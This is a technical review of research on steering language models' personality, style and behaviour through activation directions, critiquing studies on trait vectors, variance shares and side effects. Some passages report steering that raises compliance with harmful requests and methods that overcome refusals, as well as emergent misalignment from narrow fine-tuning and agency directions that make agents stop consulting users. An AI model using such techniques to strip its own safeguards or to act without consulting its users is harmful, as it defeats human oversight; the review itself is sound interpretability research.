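PERSONA also tested whether side effects add up. The nervous vector alone raised carelessness by 7.7 points, and the inventive vector alone raised it by 0.7. Together they raised it by 8.4, exactly the sum. This supports simple addition at moderate strength, but it is only one combination, and the paper's other scores had uncertainties of about one point.

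Personality steering also affected refusal. The unsteered model gave unsafe replies to 25.3% of harmful requests. Adding the inventive vector raised this to 29.8%, and adding its opposite, "consistent", lowered it to 20.5%. The paper gives no uncertainty estimates for these figures. If the differences are real, making a model more inventive also makes it more likely to do what the user asks.

### Twenty kinds of behaviour

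The Big Five traits are broad, and most have a socially desirable end. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead studied 20 narrower behaviours, such as keeping things organised, taking financial risks and yielding to pressure. In each scenario, the model chooses between two sensible actions, such as sorting a spice cupboard or leaving the jars where they are. To find a direction, they wrote a rationale for each action and averaged the difference between the model's activations on the two rationales. They call this direction a behavioural mode axis.

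In Llama-3.1-8B, the median absolute cosine between two axes was 0.13, and 85% of the 190 pairs were below 0.3. The median for the Big Five table was 0.39, so the axes are much closer to orthogonal than the Big Five directions. They are still more aligned than random pairs in 4,096 dimensions, which typically have a cosine of about 0.01.

The choice of traits probably explains part of the difference. Both courses of action are meant to be reasonable, which should remove the contrast between good and bad characters that the Big Five directions seem to share. Organisation and productiveness, both part of conscientiousness in the Big Five, had a cosine of only 0.03. The main exception was risk-taking, where cosines between kinds of risk ranged from 0.44 to 0.87.

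The result also depends on how an axis is estimated. Liu and colleagues also built axes from the actions themselves instead of the rationales. The two axes for the same behaviour had an average cosine of 0.37, lower than some cosines between different kinds of risk-taking. The rationale axis made the model leave groceries unsorted because it preferred to improvise, while the action axis led to the same choice but the model said it wasn't in the mood to unpack. An axis can therefore produce the intended choice through a different trait.

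Liu and colleagues then applied axes to scenarios about other behaviours. They steered the model in both directions along each axis and measured the difference in how often it chose the target behaviour's "low" option, such as the less organised one.

| Axis used | Average difference in choices (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The behaviour's own axis | 77.9 |
| Another axis, average cosine 0.48 | 63.0 |
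| Another axis, average cosine 0.14 | 28.0 |
| Another axis, average cosine 0.01 | 42.8 |
| Random direction | 9.1 |

Axes nearly orthogonal to a behaviour's own axis had more than half its effect on that behaviour, and more effect than axes with a moderate cosine similarity to it. All the axes acted at the same layer and strength, and random directions had much less effect. This is good evidence that orthogonal directions can affect the same choices, at least in this model.

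Their effects on the model's reasons were more distinct. In one scenario, the organisation and sensation-seeking axes both led the model to leave its recipes scattered, so measuring only the choice would make these traits look the same. With the organisation axis, the stated reason was that sorting the recipes would impose more structure than cooking needed, while the sensation-seeking axis led the model to describe the search as a treasure hunt.

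Some of the shared effect could also come from the format. The scenario template makes the low option Option A, so unless Liu and colleagues shuffled the options, a general preference for A would look like an effect on behaviour.

### Self-description and behaviour

The effect of one trait on another may also depend on whether the model is describing itself or making a choice. Liu and colleagues gave nine models standard personality questionnaires and compared the answers with the models' choices in the scenarios. Answers and choices differed by 22.7 percentage points on average. The largest gap, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset, which models often reported more than they showed in their choices.

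These gaps matter for the Big Five results because Bhandari and colleagues used interview questions based on a personality questionnaire. Steering may make a model describe itself as calmer, kinder and more diligent without changing all three behaviours when it carries out a task. Testing this would require steering a model along one direction and measuring both its answers about itself and its choices.

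### Does agency act as one trait?

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, estimated directions for five traits that matter when a model works as an agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks and deference. The model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts, which uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. The model then worked on 50 tasks in which it could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user questions.

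The table gives the effect of each direction as a difference in means divided by the standard deviation.

| Direction added | Avoids asking the user | Uses other tools |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 |
| Risk-taking | 1.29 | 0.26 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 |

All five directions made the model less likely to ask the user, although no two had a cosine similarity above 0.086. Yap concludes that they all affect a shared tendency to act independently instead of deferring to the user, which he calls agency.

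The evidence is strongest for autonomy and tool use. The persistence and risk-taking directions produced the largest scores in the first column, but an agent that does nothing also avoids asking the user. This seems to be what happened, since Yap found that these directions mainly suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions. The deference direction increased action, although it was supposed to make the model more deferential. Either it represents something else, such as following instructions literally, or asking the user is a poor measure of deference.

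The small cosines are also hard to interpret, as Yap acknowledges, because the directions come from four different layers, and an attribute's direction can change between layers. Only the tool-use and risk-taking directions come from the same layer, and their cosine is −0.065. Steering with either one made the model ask the user fewer questions, but Yap did not test random vectors of the same size, so this shared effect could partly come from disturbing the model in general. Liu and colleagues' results are better evidence that the geometry of the directions doesn't determine how they affect behaviour.

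Even the directions that increased action differed in what they made the agent do. With the autonomy direction, 48% of its tool calls ran code, while with the tool-use direction, 88% were web searches.

### Combining traits

Zeng and colleagues steered two traits at once in Qwen3-8B, testing all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. They added both traits' vectors at high strength in the same layer, and counted a pair as destructive if both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when steered alone. Some pairs were destructive, but only pairs in which the model normally showed neither trait.

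A trait that the model shows by default can remain strong even if its vector contributes nothing, so that pattern doesn't mean that default traits have more independent directions. Adding two vectors also disturbs the activations more than adding one, so some failures may come from the total steering strength rather than a conflict between the traits. Testing two weaker vectors could help separate these explanations.

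In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) also found that simply adding several trait vectors fails because they interfere. Their method, Sequential Adaptive Steering, makes the vectors orthogonal before combining them. But Bhandari and colleagues' results suggest that developers still need to measure every trait after combining the vectors, not just the ones they meant to change.

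*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality descriptions in a prompt consistently outweighed steering vectors. Steering may therefore have smaller or different side effects when a company's system prompt already specifies a character than it does in tests with neutral prompts.

### Factors in behaviour scores

Researchers also look for shared traits by comparing scores, without examining a model's internals. Factor analysis finds a small number of underlying scores, or factors, that account for the correlations among many measurements. According to Liu and colleagues, one earlier study applied it to adjective ratings of interviews with language models and found five factors that differed from the human Big Five.

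A factor of this kind describes how scores vary together across models, which is different from a direction in one model's activation space. Suppose three models score 2, 5 and 8 for warmth and 3, 6 and 9 for flattery. One factor explains all the variation, because each model's flattery score is one point higher than its warmth score. Warmth and flattery could still have orthogonal directions inside each model, if the developers who trained for more warmth also trained for more flattery.

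Conversely, steering might raise warmth and flattery together in every model, while differences in training leave their unsteered scores uncorrelated across models. A factor that explains most of the variation between models therefore can't show whether a developer could change one trait in a particular model without changing the others. The same applies to Zhang and Chen's finding that models that yield more to a user also tend to yield more to a group.

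## How much variance do these directions carry, and does model size matter?

A claim that a direction carries some percentage of the variance means little without an answer to the question "share of what?" Studies of style and behaviour use four different totals:

- the variance of activations across ordinary replies;
- the energy or variance of contrasts, such as the differences between warm and curt versions of the same replies (energy is the sum of the squared entries, and variance is what remains after subtracting the average contrast);
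- the variance among role or trait vectors, each of which is an average over many replies;
- the energy of a weight update.

These shares of variance cannot establish whether two attributes are separate. They are mainly relevant to geometric separation, because if hundreds of traits fit into a few directions, some of the traits must overlap.

### One style direction, several shares

Suppose an activation has 100 coordinates. The first 99 represent content and vary independently across replies, each with a variance of 1. The last represents style and is 1 in warm replies and −1 in curt ones. If warm and curt replies are equally common, its variance is also 1, so style accounts for 1% of the total variance.

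Subtracting each curt reply from the warm reply with the same content cancels the content and leaves $(0,\dots,0,2)$ every time. Style accounts for all the energy of these differences but none of their variance. Because they are identical, subtracting their average leaves zero, and PCA would find no direction. Sharma and colleagues' refusal subspaces have a milder form of this problem, since they also leave out the average difference. If the two replies in each pair had unrelated content, each content coordinate of the difference would have a variance of 2, and style would account for only $4/(198+4)$, or 2%, of the energy.

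Averaging over replies increases style's share of the variance. Suppose a model plays many characters, half of them warm and half curt, and a researcher averages 1,200 replies for each. The content variance shrinks to 1/1,200 per coordinate, or about 0.08 in total, while the style variance stays at 1. Style then accounts for 92% of the variance among the character vectors.

The share of a weight update's energy that falls in a subspace depends on what the training changed, not on how much the activations vary. Training that only made the model warmer could produce an update entirely along the style coordinate. In real models, the share can be small even when it exceeds chance. For example, an update with twice the share expected by chance in a rank-50 subspace may have only 2.4% of its energy there.

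Style can be easy to remove even when it accounts for a small share of the total variance. In this example, projecting out the last coordinate removes style completely and keeps 99% of the variance.

### How many directions do personas need?

Lu and colleagues reported two of these shares in their study of the Assistant Axis. They combined five system prompts for each of their 275 roles with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A language model then sorted the replies into full and partial role-play. A role could have a separate vector for each category, so the number of vectors differed between models. They repeated the analysis with 240 traits, contrasting replies that showed a trait with those that didn't.

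| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of variance | Trait vectors | Components for 70% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 239 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 240 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 240 | 7 |

The study plots the first component's share of the variance but doesn't give the exact number. We can still work out a minimum from the number of components that together hold 70% of the variance. If four components hold 70% of the variance among Gemma's role vectors, the largest must hold at least a quarter of that, or 17.5%. The same calculation gives a minimum of 8.8% for Qwen and 3.7% for Llama.

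The first component arranges the roles in much the same way in all three models. Lu and colleagues measured each role's cosine similarity with the component and correlated these values between models. Every correlation was above 0.92. Bards and ghosts are at one end, and evaluators and consultants are at the other, close to the default assistant. Later components agree less across models. For the second, the correlation is 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. These correlations don't measure a component's share of the variance, which could be large in one model and small in another.

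This first component seems to mix style with behaviour. A bard and an evaluator differ in vocabulary as well as in what they do, and steering models strongly away from the assistant end made them write mystical, theatrical prose as well as take on new identities. The 240 trait vectors include both styles, such as "concise" and "poetic", and behaviours, such as "conscientious" and "impulsive", yet four to seven components account for 70% of their variance. If the vectors were all perpendicular and equally long, that would take 168 components. Some components also combine the two kinds of trait. Gemma's second component, for example, has "concise" and "closure-seeking" at one end and "curious" and "generous" at the other. Styles and behaviours could still differ in the remaining 30% of the variance.

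Lu and colleagues also found that the persona components account for between 19.4% and 33.6% of total activation variance in 18,777 assistant replies to prompts from a chat dataset. If this range covers all the components, random subspaces of the same rank would hold about 5–10%, so the persona subspace holds more variance than expected by chance, but not overwhelmingly more.

Some of the variance along a persona direction probably comes from the subject of the conversation rather than from the persona. In simulated conversations, the meaning of the user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in the model's position along the Assistant Axis. Requests for checklists kept the model near the assistant end, while demands to describe its inner experience moved it away.

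Most of this structure seems to exist before post-training. When the base version of Gemma processed the post-trained version's replies, its first three role components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the post-trained model. But both models processed the same text, so some of the similarity could come from the replies themselves.

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, extracted directions from Qwen 2.5-7B for 385 traits, each with two poles, such as cowardly and brave. The model played fictional characters known for each pole in ten scenarios, and the direction was the difference between the average activations for the two poles. The first component accounted for 37% of the variance among the directions and the second for 22%. The two main axes correspond to social warmth and intellectual competence, which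 psychologists had already found in people's impressions of one another.

A given percentage is more striking when there are more vectors. Among five perpendicular directions, the baseline for the Big Five, each component holds 20% of the variance. Among 385, each holds 0.26%, so 37% is more than 140 times the baseline.

The choice of characters may have increased the concentration. Geng and colleagues used the five characters that people had rated highest or lowest on each trait. If the same five characters are rated kindest and gentlest, the model role-plays the same characters for both traits, and the two directions will be similar even if it represents kindness and gentleness differently. The same ratings were also the human benchmark. Across 220 traits, the model's trait similarities correlated with those in the human ratings at 0.775 with character names and 0.635 without them. Much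 of the structure therefore doesn't depend on the names, but the 37% figure comes from the version that used them.

### Is the effect of post-training low-rank?

Several studies conclude that alignment or misalignment occupies only a few dimensions. *Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B on 80 pairs of replies, each with one reply that human raters preferred and one they rejected. It used activation patching to replace the base model's activations at one layer with those of the tuned model, then measured how this changed the difference in log-probability between the preferred and rejected replies.

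Chaudhury reports that patching in the full activations at one middle layer had an average effect of 160.3. Patching in a version rebuilt from their four leading singular components gave 161.6, so four components were enough to reproduce the effect. But the paper gives two figures for the share of variance these components explain: about 15% in the text and 0.986 in a table. They conflict unless they refer to different totals. The components also come from the tuned model's activations rather than from the difference between the two models, so neither figure measures the share of what alignment changed.

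The effect is also suspiciously large. A change of 160 in log-probability multiplies the odds of the preferred reply by about $10^{69}$, far more than a change in preference would normally produce. Patching might instead make every token less likely. If it lowered the log-probability by 5 per token and the rejected reply were 32 tokens longer, the measure would rise by 160 without any change in preference.

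Gulati and Raval (2026) report in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* that about ten components account for 60–70% of the variance of misaligned activations. They fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, which accepts images and text, to give racially stereotyped answers about photographs of faces. The model then also gave harmful replies to unrelated questions.

They describe the ten components as a misalignment subspace, but the components' share of the energy is again measured against the total for the fine-tuned model's own activations. There is no comparable figure for the original model, whose activations might be just as concentrated. The formula also doesn't subtract the average activation, so the average can dominate the result. In the 100-coordinate example, adding 15 to one content coordinate in every reply would give the leading component about 70% of the energy,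 even though a constant can't distinguish one reply from another.

Gulati and Raval did use a real contrast for steering, the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations. Subtracting it lowered the misalignment score from 70.7 to, at best, 50.4 out of 100. This direction therefore affects the behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference between the two models it accounts for.

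Contrastive principal component analysis compares the two models more directly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SKIN-DEEP*, applied it to instruction-tuned models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and their base versions, using 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless instructions of matching length. It looks for a direction that varies much more in the aligned model than in the base model:

$$v=\arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\;v^\top\left(\Sigma_{\text{aligned}}-\alpha\,\Sigma_{\text{base}}\right)v$$

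Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of a model's activations, so $v^\top\Sigma v$ is the variance along $v$. The number $\alpha$ sets the penalty for variance that the base model already had.

Lee and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 100, which favours directions along which the base model had little variance. Suppose the variance along one direction grows from 1 to 5 during post-training. Its score is $5-100=-95$. If the variance along another grows from 0.001 to 0.2, its score is $0.2-0.1=0.1$, so it ranks higher even though its variance in the aligned model is 25 times smaller. A direction found this way can be very different from the direction of largest change.

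The study measures how well a direction separates harmful from harmless prompts, but doesn't report how much of the total variance the direction carries. It uses Cohen's $d$, the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread within each group. On new prompts, $d$ was between 2.71 and 3.23 in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. If the groups are equally large, a $d$ of 3 means that the difference between harmful and harmless prompts accounts for 69% of the variance along that direction, but the direction could still carry only a tiny part of the total variance.

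This is evidence that the models' activations differ between harmful and harmless requests. It doesn't isolate the decision to refuse, because the two groups also differ in topic. The team chose $\alpha$ by how well a probe separated the groups, so it is less surprising that the method found directions separating them.

### Do concepts lie in low-variance directions?

Acharya and colleagues found that word-level concepts lean towards the unembedding's low-variance directions. They studied 27 concept directions built from pairs of words, such as different forms of a verb, and scored how each concept's energy was distributed among the unembedding's directions. A score of zero means the energy follows the variance, and a negative score means it leans towards low-variance directions.

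Concept directions scored −0.28 on average, and the score was negative in all 17 base models. But random vectors also scored below zero in these models, between −0.16 and −0.28, because they favour low-variance directions relative to the variance those directions hold. If two directions hold 90% and 10% of the variance, a random vector still has half its energy in each on average. Concept directions scored lower than random vectors in 13 models, and 0.08 lower on average across all 17. The exceptions were two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE.

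We can't infer from these results where tone or refusal lies. Unembedding variance is how much the vectors for different tokens vary along a direction, while activation variance is how much the model's internal state varies along it between texts. A formality direction could therefore have high activation variance and low unembedding variance. Acharya and colleagues also limit their claims to word-level concepts, mostly ones that a single token can express, while a warm tone or a refusal can develop over a whole reply.

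Style is especially hard to predict from these results. In six of eight models tested on English, information about parts of speech, unlike word meaning, was mainly in the high-variance directions. Formality depends on both grammar and word choice, so it could lie in either the high-variance or the low-variance directions. Researchers would need to measure how much variance style and behaviour directions carry, compared with random vectors, in both the unembedding and the activations.

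### Comparing model sizes

None of these studies measures how much variance a style or behaviour direction accounts for at several sizes of one model family, so they don't establish a scaling law. A fair comparison would use the same prompts and training method at every size, match layers by relative depth, and estimate each direction repeatedly to allow for noise.

The clearest comparison of variance shares at two model sizes is for word meanings. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, each from ten pairs of antonyms. The first three components accounted for more than 45% of the variance among the axes in Llama 3.2 3B and more than 33% in Llama 3.1 70B, compared with the 9.4% expected if the axes were orthogonal. The axes therefore overlap in both models but seem less concentrated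 in the larger one.

The difference may come from layer depth rather than model size. Kozlowski and Boutyline took activations 30% of the way through the smaller model and 50% of the way through the larger one, because the semantic structure emerged at different depths. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance in Llama 3.1 70B rose sharply in the middle layers during a word-finding task. That study used a different measure and different activations, but its result shows why comparisons between model sizes need to control for depth.

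The share of variance also depends on which total it is measured against. Kozlowski and Boutyline placed 360 words on the 32 axes and analysed the resulting scores instead of the axes. The first three components then accounted for more than 70% of the variance in both models. These scores depend on which words the researchers chose as well as on the angles between the axes.

Steering was weaker in the larger model. Kozlowski and Boutyline moved a word's activation along one axis and measured how the model rated the word on the others. Moving "piano" toward "beautiful", for example, could also make the model rate it as softer. These side effects were larger on axes with a higher cosine similarity to the steered one. They were much smaller in the 70B model, but the intended effects were smaller too. If steering changes the intended rating by 20 points and another by 10 in a small model, but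 by 4 and 2 in a large one, the side effect is still half as large as the intended effect. Kozlowski and Boutyline attribute the smaller side effects to greater resistance to steering, not to more independent axes.

In Lu and colleagues' analysis, the number of role components rises from 4 in Gemma to 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. This could also mean that personas need more dimensions in larger models, but the three models come from different families, and Gemma and Qwen are nearly the same size. For traits, those two models need the same number of components. Llama also had fewer role vectors than the others, so the analyses didn't cover exactly the same set.

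The nearest thing to a like-for-like series comes from Lee and colleagues, who measured how far apart harmful and harmless prompts were in four sizes of Qwen-2.5:

| Parameters | Layers | Largest separation ($d$) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 36 | 2.46 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 3.01 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 3.28 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 3.27 |

Separation rises up to 14 billion parameters and then levels off. Each score is the highest from any of the model's layers, so deeper models have more chances to score highly. Formatting had a larger effect than size. The scores in the table are for prompts without Qwen's chat format, and adding it raised the 7B model's score to 7.35. Style measurements could be just as sensitive to formatting.

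Other measures don't consistently rise with size. Aamir and Bin Adil's scores for giving in to pushback were higher in Qwen's 7B model than in its 14B model. Acharya and colleagues' concept directions tended towards low-variance directions almost equally in Qwen2.5 0.5B (−0.356) and 14B (−0.346). The tendency was weaker in Llama 3.2 3B (−0.159), so in these examples the model family made more difference than a 28-fold increase in size.

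There is some evidence that model size affects the subspaces involved in a skill. Xu and colleagues gave models examples of descriptions followed by the words they described, then asked for the word that matched a new description. They identified a subspace shared by the middle and late layers and compared its structure when the examples changed. In larger models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, the structure was more stable and interventions on the subspace had stronger effects. The smaller models were also less accurate at the task, so the greater stability may reflect better performance rather than size itself.

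## Can style and behaviour be changed without loss of accuracy or skill?

Several of the interventions described so far had a cost. Ponkshe and colleagues' projections lowered mathematical accuracy along with harmfulness, Nadaf's removed the behaviour that the fine-tuning data taught, and Xu and Sheng's style edits slightly lowered the quality of replies. It is tempting to conclude that the attribute and the skill share directions. But accuracy can fall after steering for at least four reasons, and each predicts something different:

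- The attribute and the skill share directions. The loss should then appear even with gentle steering, and shrink when the steering vector avoids the shared part.
- The steering is too strong. Because layers rescale their input, a very long steering vector shrinks everything else. A random vector of the same length should then do similar damage.
- The steering damages fluency. The model can still pick out the right answer but writes garbled text, so scores on multiple-choice questions should hold up better than scores for written answers.
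- The test rewards the old style. A grader may expect plain prose, for example, or a short answer. Scoring the same replies under different rules should then change the result.

Only shared directions would mean that the attribute and the skill are hard to separate inside the model.

### False answers in a Shakespearean style

*StyliTruth* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that steering a model towards a literary style made its answers less truthful. It used the two styles from DRESS, Shakespeare and *Dream of the Red Chamber*. It measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA and a Chinese translation of it. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

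To find the cause, Shen and colleagues computed two differences in each attention head: the mean difference between stylised and ordinary answers, and the mean difference between truthful and untruthful ones. The absolute cosine between these differences was larger in heads where probes could read both attributes well than in other heads (p = 0.01). They conclude that style steering disturbs truthfulness through these shared heads.

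Noise could produce the same pattern. Probes do best in heads where the classes differ clearly, and the mean differences are also most reliable there. In the other heads, noise pulls the cosines towards zero, even if style and truth overlap just as much. A direct test would steer style only in heads that don't carry truth and check whether the loss disappears, but the paper doesn't report one.

### Orthogonal deflation

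StyliTruth's remedy is to steer towards the style and towards truth at the same time, using perpendicular directions:

1. Train a style probe and a truth probe on every head, and keep the most accurate heads for each attribute. Some heads will be on both lists.
2. In each style head, find the $K$ leading style directions with SVD, as DRESS does. They form the columns of $V_s$.
3. In each head that is only on the truth list, do the same with the differences between truthful and untruthful answers, $\Delta A_t$. In a head on both lists, remove the style subspace from these differences first, then apply SVD to what remains:

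$$\widetilde{\Delta A}_t=\Delta A_t\,(I-V_sV_s^\top)$$

4. At each token, push the activation $a$ along every direction $v_i$ that was kept, with strength

$$\lambda_i=\gamma\,\frac{\sigma_i}{d}\,(\bar a^{+}-a)\cdot v_i$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the direction's singular value, $d$ is the number of dimensions in the head, $\bar a^{+}$ is the average activation for the target attribute, and $\gamma$ sets the overall strength. The push adapts to each token, as in DRESS.

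The third step, orthogonal deflation, removes the part of the truth direction that lies along the style direction. Suppose that in a head with two dimensions, the style direction is $(1,0)$ and the truth direction is $(-0.6,0.8)$. Deflation leaves $(0,0.8)$, which is rescaled to length 1 to give the new truth direction, $(0,1)$. Moving along it no longer affects style.

Deflation stops the truth correction from changing the style, but moving along the style direction still affects truth. A style push of 5 lowers the score along the original truth direction by 3, exactly as it did before deflation. Making up for this takes a truth push of 3.75 units along $(0,1)$.

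### How much truthfulness came back?

GPT-4o was told to ignore style and judge whether each answer was correct and whether it was helpful. The truth score is the share of answers judged both correct and helpful. The style score is the product of style, meaning and fluency that Ma and colleagues used for DRESS. The table compares DRESS, which steers only style, with StyliTruth.

| Model | Style and language | Style score, DRESS → StyliTruth | Truth score, DRESS → StyliTruth |
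|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 14B | *Red Chamber*, Chinese | 10.5% → 15.5% | 30.6% → 50.0% |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | Shakespeare, English | 20.4% → 21.9% | 33.3% → 38.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | *Red Chamber*, Chinese | 11.2% → 13.7% | 37.5% → 47.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | Shakespeare, English | 11.2% → 19.6% | 23.6% → 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | *Red Chamber*, Chinese | 13.6% → 14.4% | 45.8% → 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Shakespeare, English | 15.6% → 22.5% | 26.4% → 36.1% |
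| Llama-3 8B | *Red Chamber*, Chinese | 11.5% → 13.6% | 40.3% → 41.7% |
| Llama-3 8B | Shakespeare, English | 14.2% → 16.1% | 20.8% → 32.5% |

StyliTruth did better than DRESS on both scores in every row. But the 14B model's truth score in Chinese was 68.1% without steering, so StyliTruth recovered only about half of what DRESS had lost there.

Some of the differences are also small. Every truth score for the 14B model is a multiple of 1/72, which is consistent with a test of 72 questions. If so, the improvement for Shakespeare in that model would be from 24 good answers to 28. The truth directions and the test questions both come from TruthfulQA, so the method may have learned what a good answer to this test looks like, such as denying that there is any evidence for a claim.

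### Did the method find separate subspaces?

StyliTruth's calculation makes its two subspaces orthogonal, so their orthogonality isn't evidence about the model. Deflation would do the same to almost any pair of directions, including two noisy estimates of the same style. Shen and colleagues show that stylised and ordinary answers are easy to tell apart in the original truth subspace but largely overlap in the new one. This is also expected, because the third step removes the main style differences.

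A better test is to steer towards both attributes without deflation. Omitting deflation lowered the 14B model's truth score in Chinese from 50% to 32% and its style score from 15.5% to 11%, so deflation helps. This is probably because the truthful examples are in ordinary prose. Without deflation, steering towards truth also steers the model back towards ordinary prose, which counteracts the style steering.

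Shen and colleagues argue that deflation loses very little information about truth. If the truth differences point in random directions relative to the style subspace, the share lost is $K/d$, which they take to be tiny. But their best results came with $K=64$, and the heads in this model have 128 dimensions, so the formula gives a loss of 50%. The method is meant for shared heads, where style and truth overlap more than chance predicts, so the true loss there is probably larger.

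The StyliTruth paper also tests $K=128$, at which the style subspace fills the whole head and leaves no dimensions for a truth subspace. StyliTruth can then steer towards truth only in heads that style and truth don't share. The truth score was still 42%, ten points higher than without deflation. About half of the benefit may therefore come from removing truth steering that conflicted with the style, rather than from finding a separate truth subspace.

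Steering strength mattered more than the angle. When the method used the same strength for every token, the truth score fell to 20%. Steering more heads also lowered the style and truth scores.

Damage to fluency probably explains part of the original loss. The paper's opening example of an untruthful answer concerns which birds can add numbers as well as humans. It begins "N neth erst been documented that fowls", which looks like a garbled attempt to say that nobody has documented this. That would be correct, and the full answer in the appendix adds that birds can't match human precision. By contrast, one of the StyliTruth answers that the paper presents as a success contains the well-known misconception that medieval scholars generally believed the Earth was flat.

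StyliTruth shows that some pairs of style and truth edits do less damage than others, but not that the model represents style and truth in separate subspaces. Even the best pair made the model less truthful than it was without steering.

### Three attention heads

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied the loss of fluency more directly. They computed persona vectors for six traits (evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser") in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4.1-mini then rated replies from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

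Strong steering made the text incoherent, but scores on the general knowledge test MMLU changed by at most 0.5% for every trait except hallucination. MMLU is multiple-choice, so a model can do well on it without being able to write a sensible paragraph. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, fell modestly, but only after the text had become incoherent. A stable benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that steering is harmless.

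Izawa and colleagues suspected that the damage came from adding the vector to the residual stream, where information from all the earlier layers is mixed together. They looked for the place where each persona vector arises by comparing its direction before and after every layer's attention. In both models, the direction changed sharply at one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama) and then stayed nearly constant. They scored each head $i$ in that layer by

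$$s_i=(f_iW_i)\cdot f_{\text{attn}}$$

where $f_i$ is the mean difference in the head's output, $W_i$ is the matrix that writes this output to the stream, and $f_{\text{attn}}$ is the mean difference in the output of the whole attention layer. The same three heads stood out for all six traits. Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads, although evil and sycophancy are behaviours rather than styles. If humour and sycophancy run through the same heads, locating the heads does not separate style from behaviour.

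They then compared five ways of steering by the average trait score each could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. The results for making Qwen more humorous were:

| Where the vector came from and was added | Average trait score |
|---|---|
| Residual stream at the end of the layer | 17.8 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 |
| Output of the whole attention layer | 28.9 |
| The three heads | 60.7 |
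| The three heads and those that oppose them | 41.1 |

Steering the three heads was best in 11 of 12 tests in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The three exceptions in Llama were the tests that increased evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Hallucination is hard to test this way because invented facts lower the coherence rating, even when the writing is clear.

These results look like evidence for locating traits in components instead of directions, but in these two models the two descriptions are equivalent. Adding $\alpha f_i$ to each of the three heads changes the layer's output by

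$$\alpha\sum_{i}f_iW_i$$

The layer adds this fixed vector to the residual stream, so steering the heads is the same as steering the stream after attention along this direction. The improvement over the second row of the table comes from choosing a better direction, not from avoiding the stream.

The finding is still useful. The usual persona vector includes every difference that earlier layers have written to the residual stream, and some of those differences seem to damage fluency while adding little to the trait, so at least part of the usual loss is avoidable.

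Izawa and colleagues also used a system prompt to give Qwen a trait, then set the outputs of the high-scoring heads to zero. This greatly weakened the trait, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. Removing random heads did not weaken the trait. This is some of the best evidence that a model can lose an attribute with little loss of skill. But the model might use these heads to play any character described in a system prompt, in which case removing them wouldn't affect a trait that the model has by default.

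The heads may also be harder to find in other models. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, heads of this kind appeared in several layers. Izawa and colleagues suggest that larger models spread these functions more widely, though both models also differ in architecture from the smaller two.

### Side effects depend on the method

*StyliTruth* and *Steering at the Source* each argue for one method. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringControl*, compared five existing methods on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 17 datasets. They steered each model to answer harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less demographic bias, then measured the effects on everything else. The methods were:

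- DIM, which projects out a difference of means throughout the model;
- ACE, which projects out a difference of means at one layer and resets the score along it to an average instead of zero;
- CAA, which adds a difference of means computed from multiple-choice prompts;
- PCA, which adds the leading principal component;
- LAT, which adds the leading component of differences between randomly paired activations, at several layers.

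Effectiveness here means the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves, so raising a score from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5. Entanglement is how much the scores for other behaviours shift.

DIM was the most effective method and had the largest side effects. ACE was moderately effective with notably smaller side effects, and PCA was generally less effective with small side effects. DIM and ACE compute their directions in the same way, although the search may choose different layers for them. The side effects of removing a direction therefore seem to depend on how and where researchers remove it, as well as on what it represents.

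The results also depended on the model and the target behaviour. Only DIM and ACE were good at overcoming refusals. Reducing invented facts was the hardest task, and the methods largely failed at it in Qwen. Reducing explicit bias worked better in Qwen than in Llama.

Scores for reasoning and TruthfulQA changed relatively little, while sycophancy and the tendency to claim human traits changed more. The small changes on TruthfulQA don't necessarily conflict with Shen and colleagues' results, because the methods differed. Siu and colleagues steered behaviours rather than literary styles, and they asked the model to choose between two answers, whereas Shen and colleagues had it write its own.

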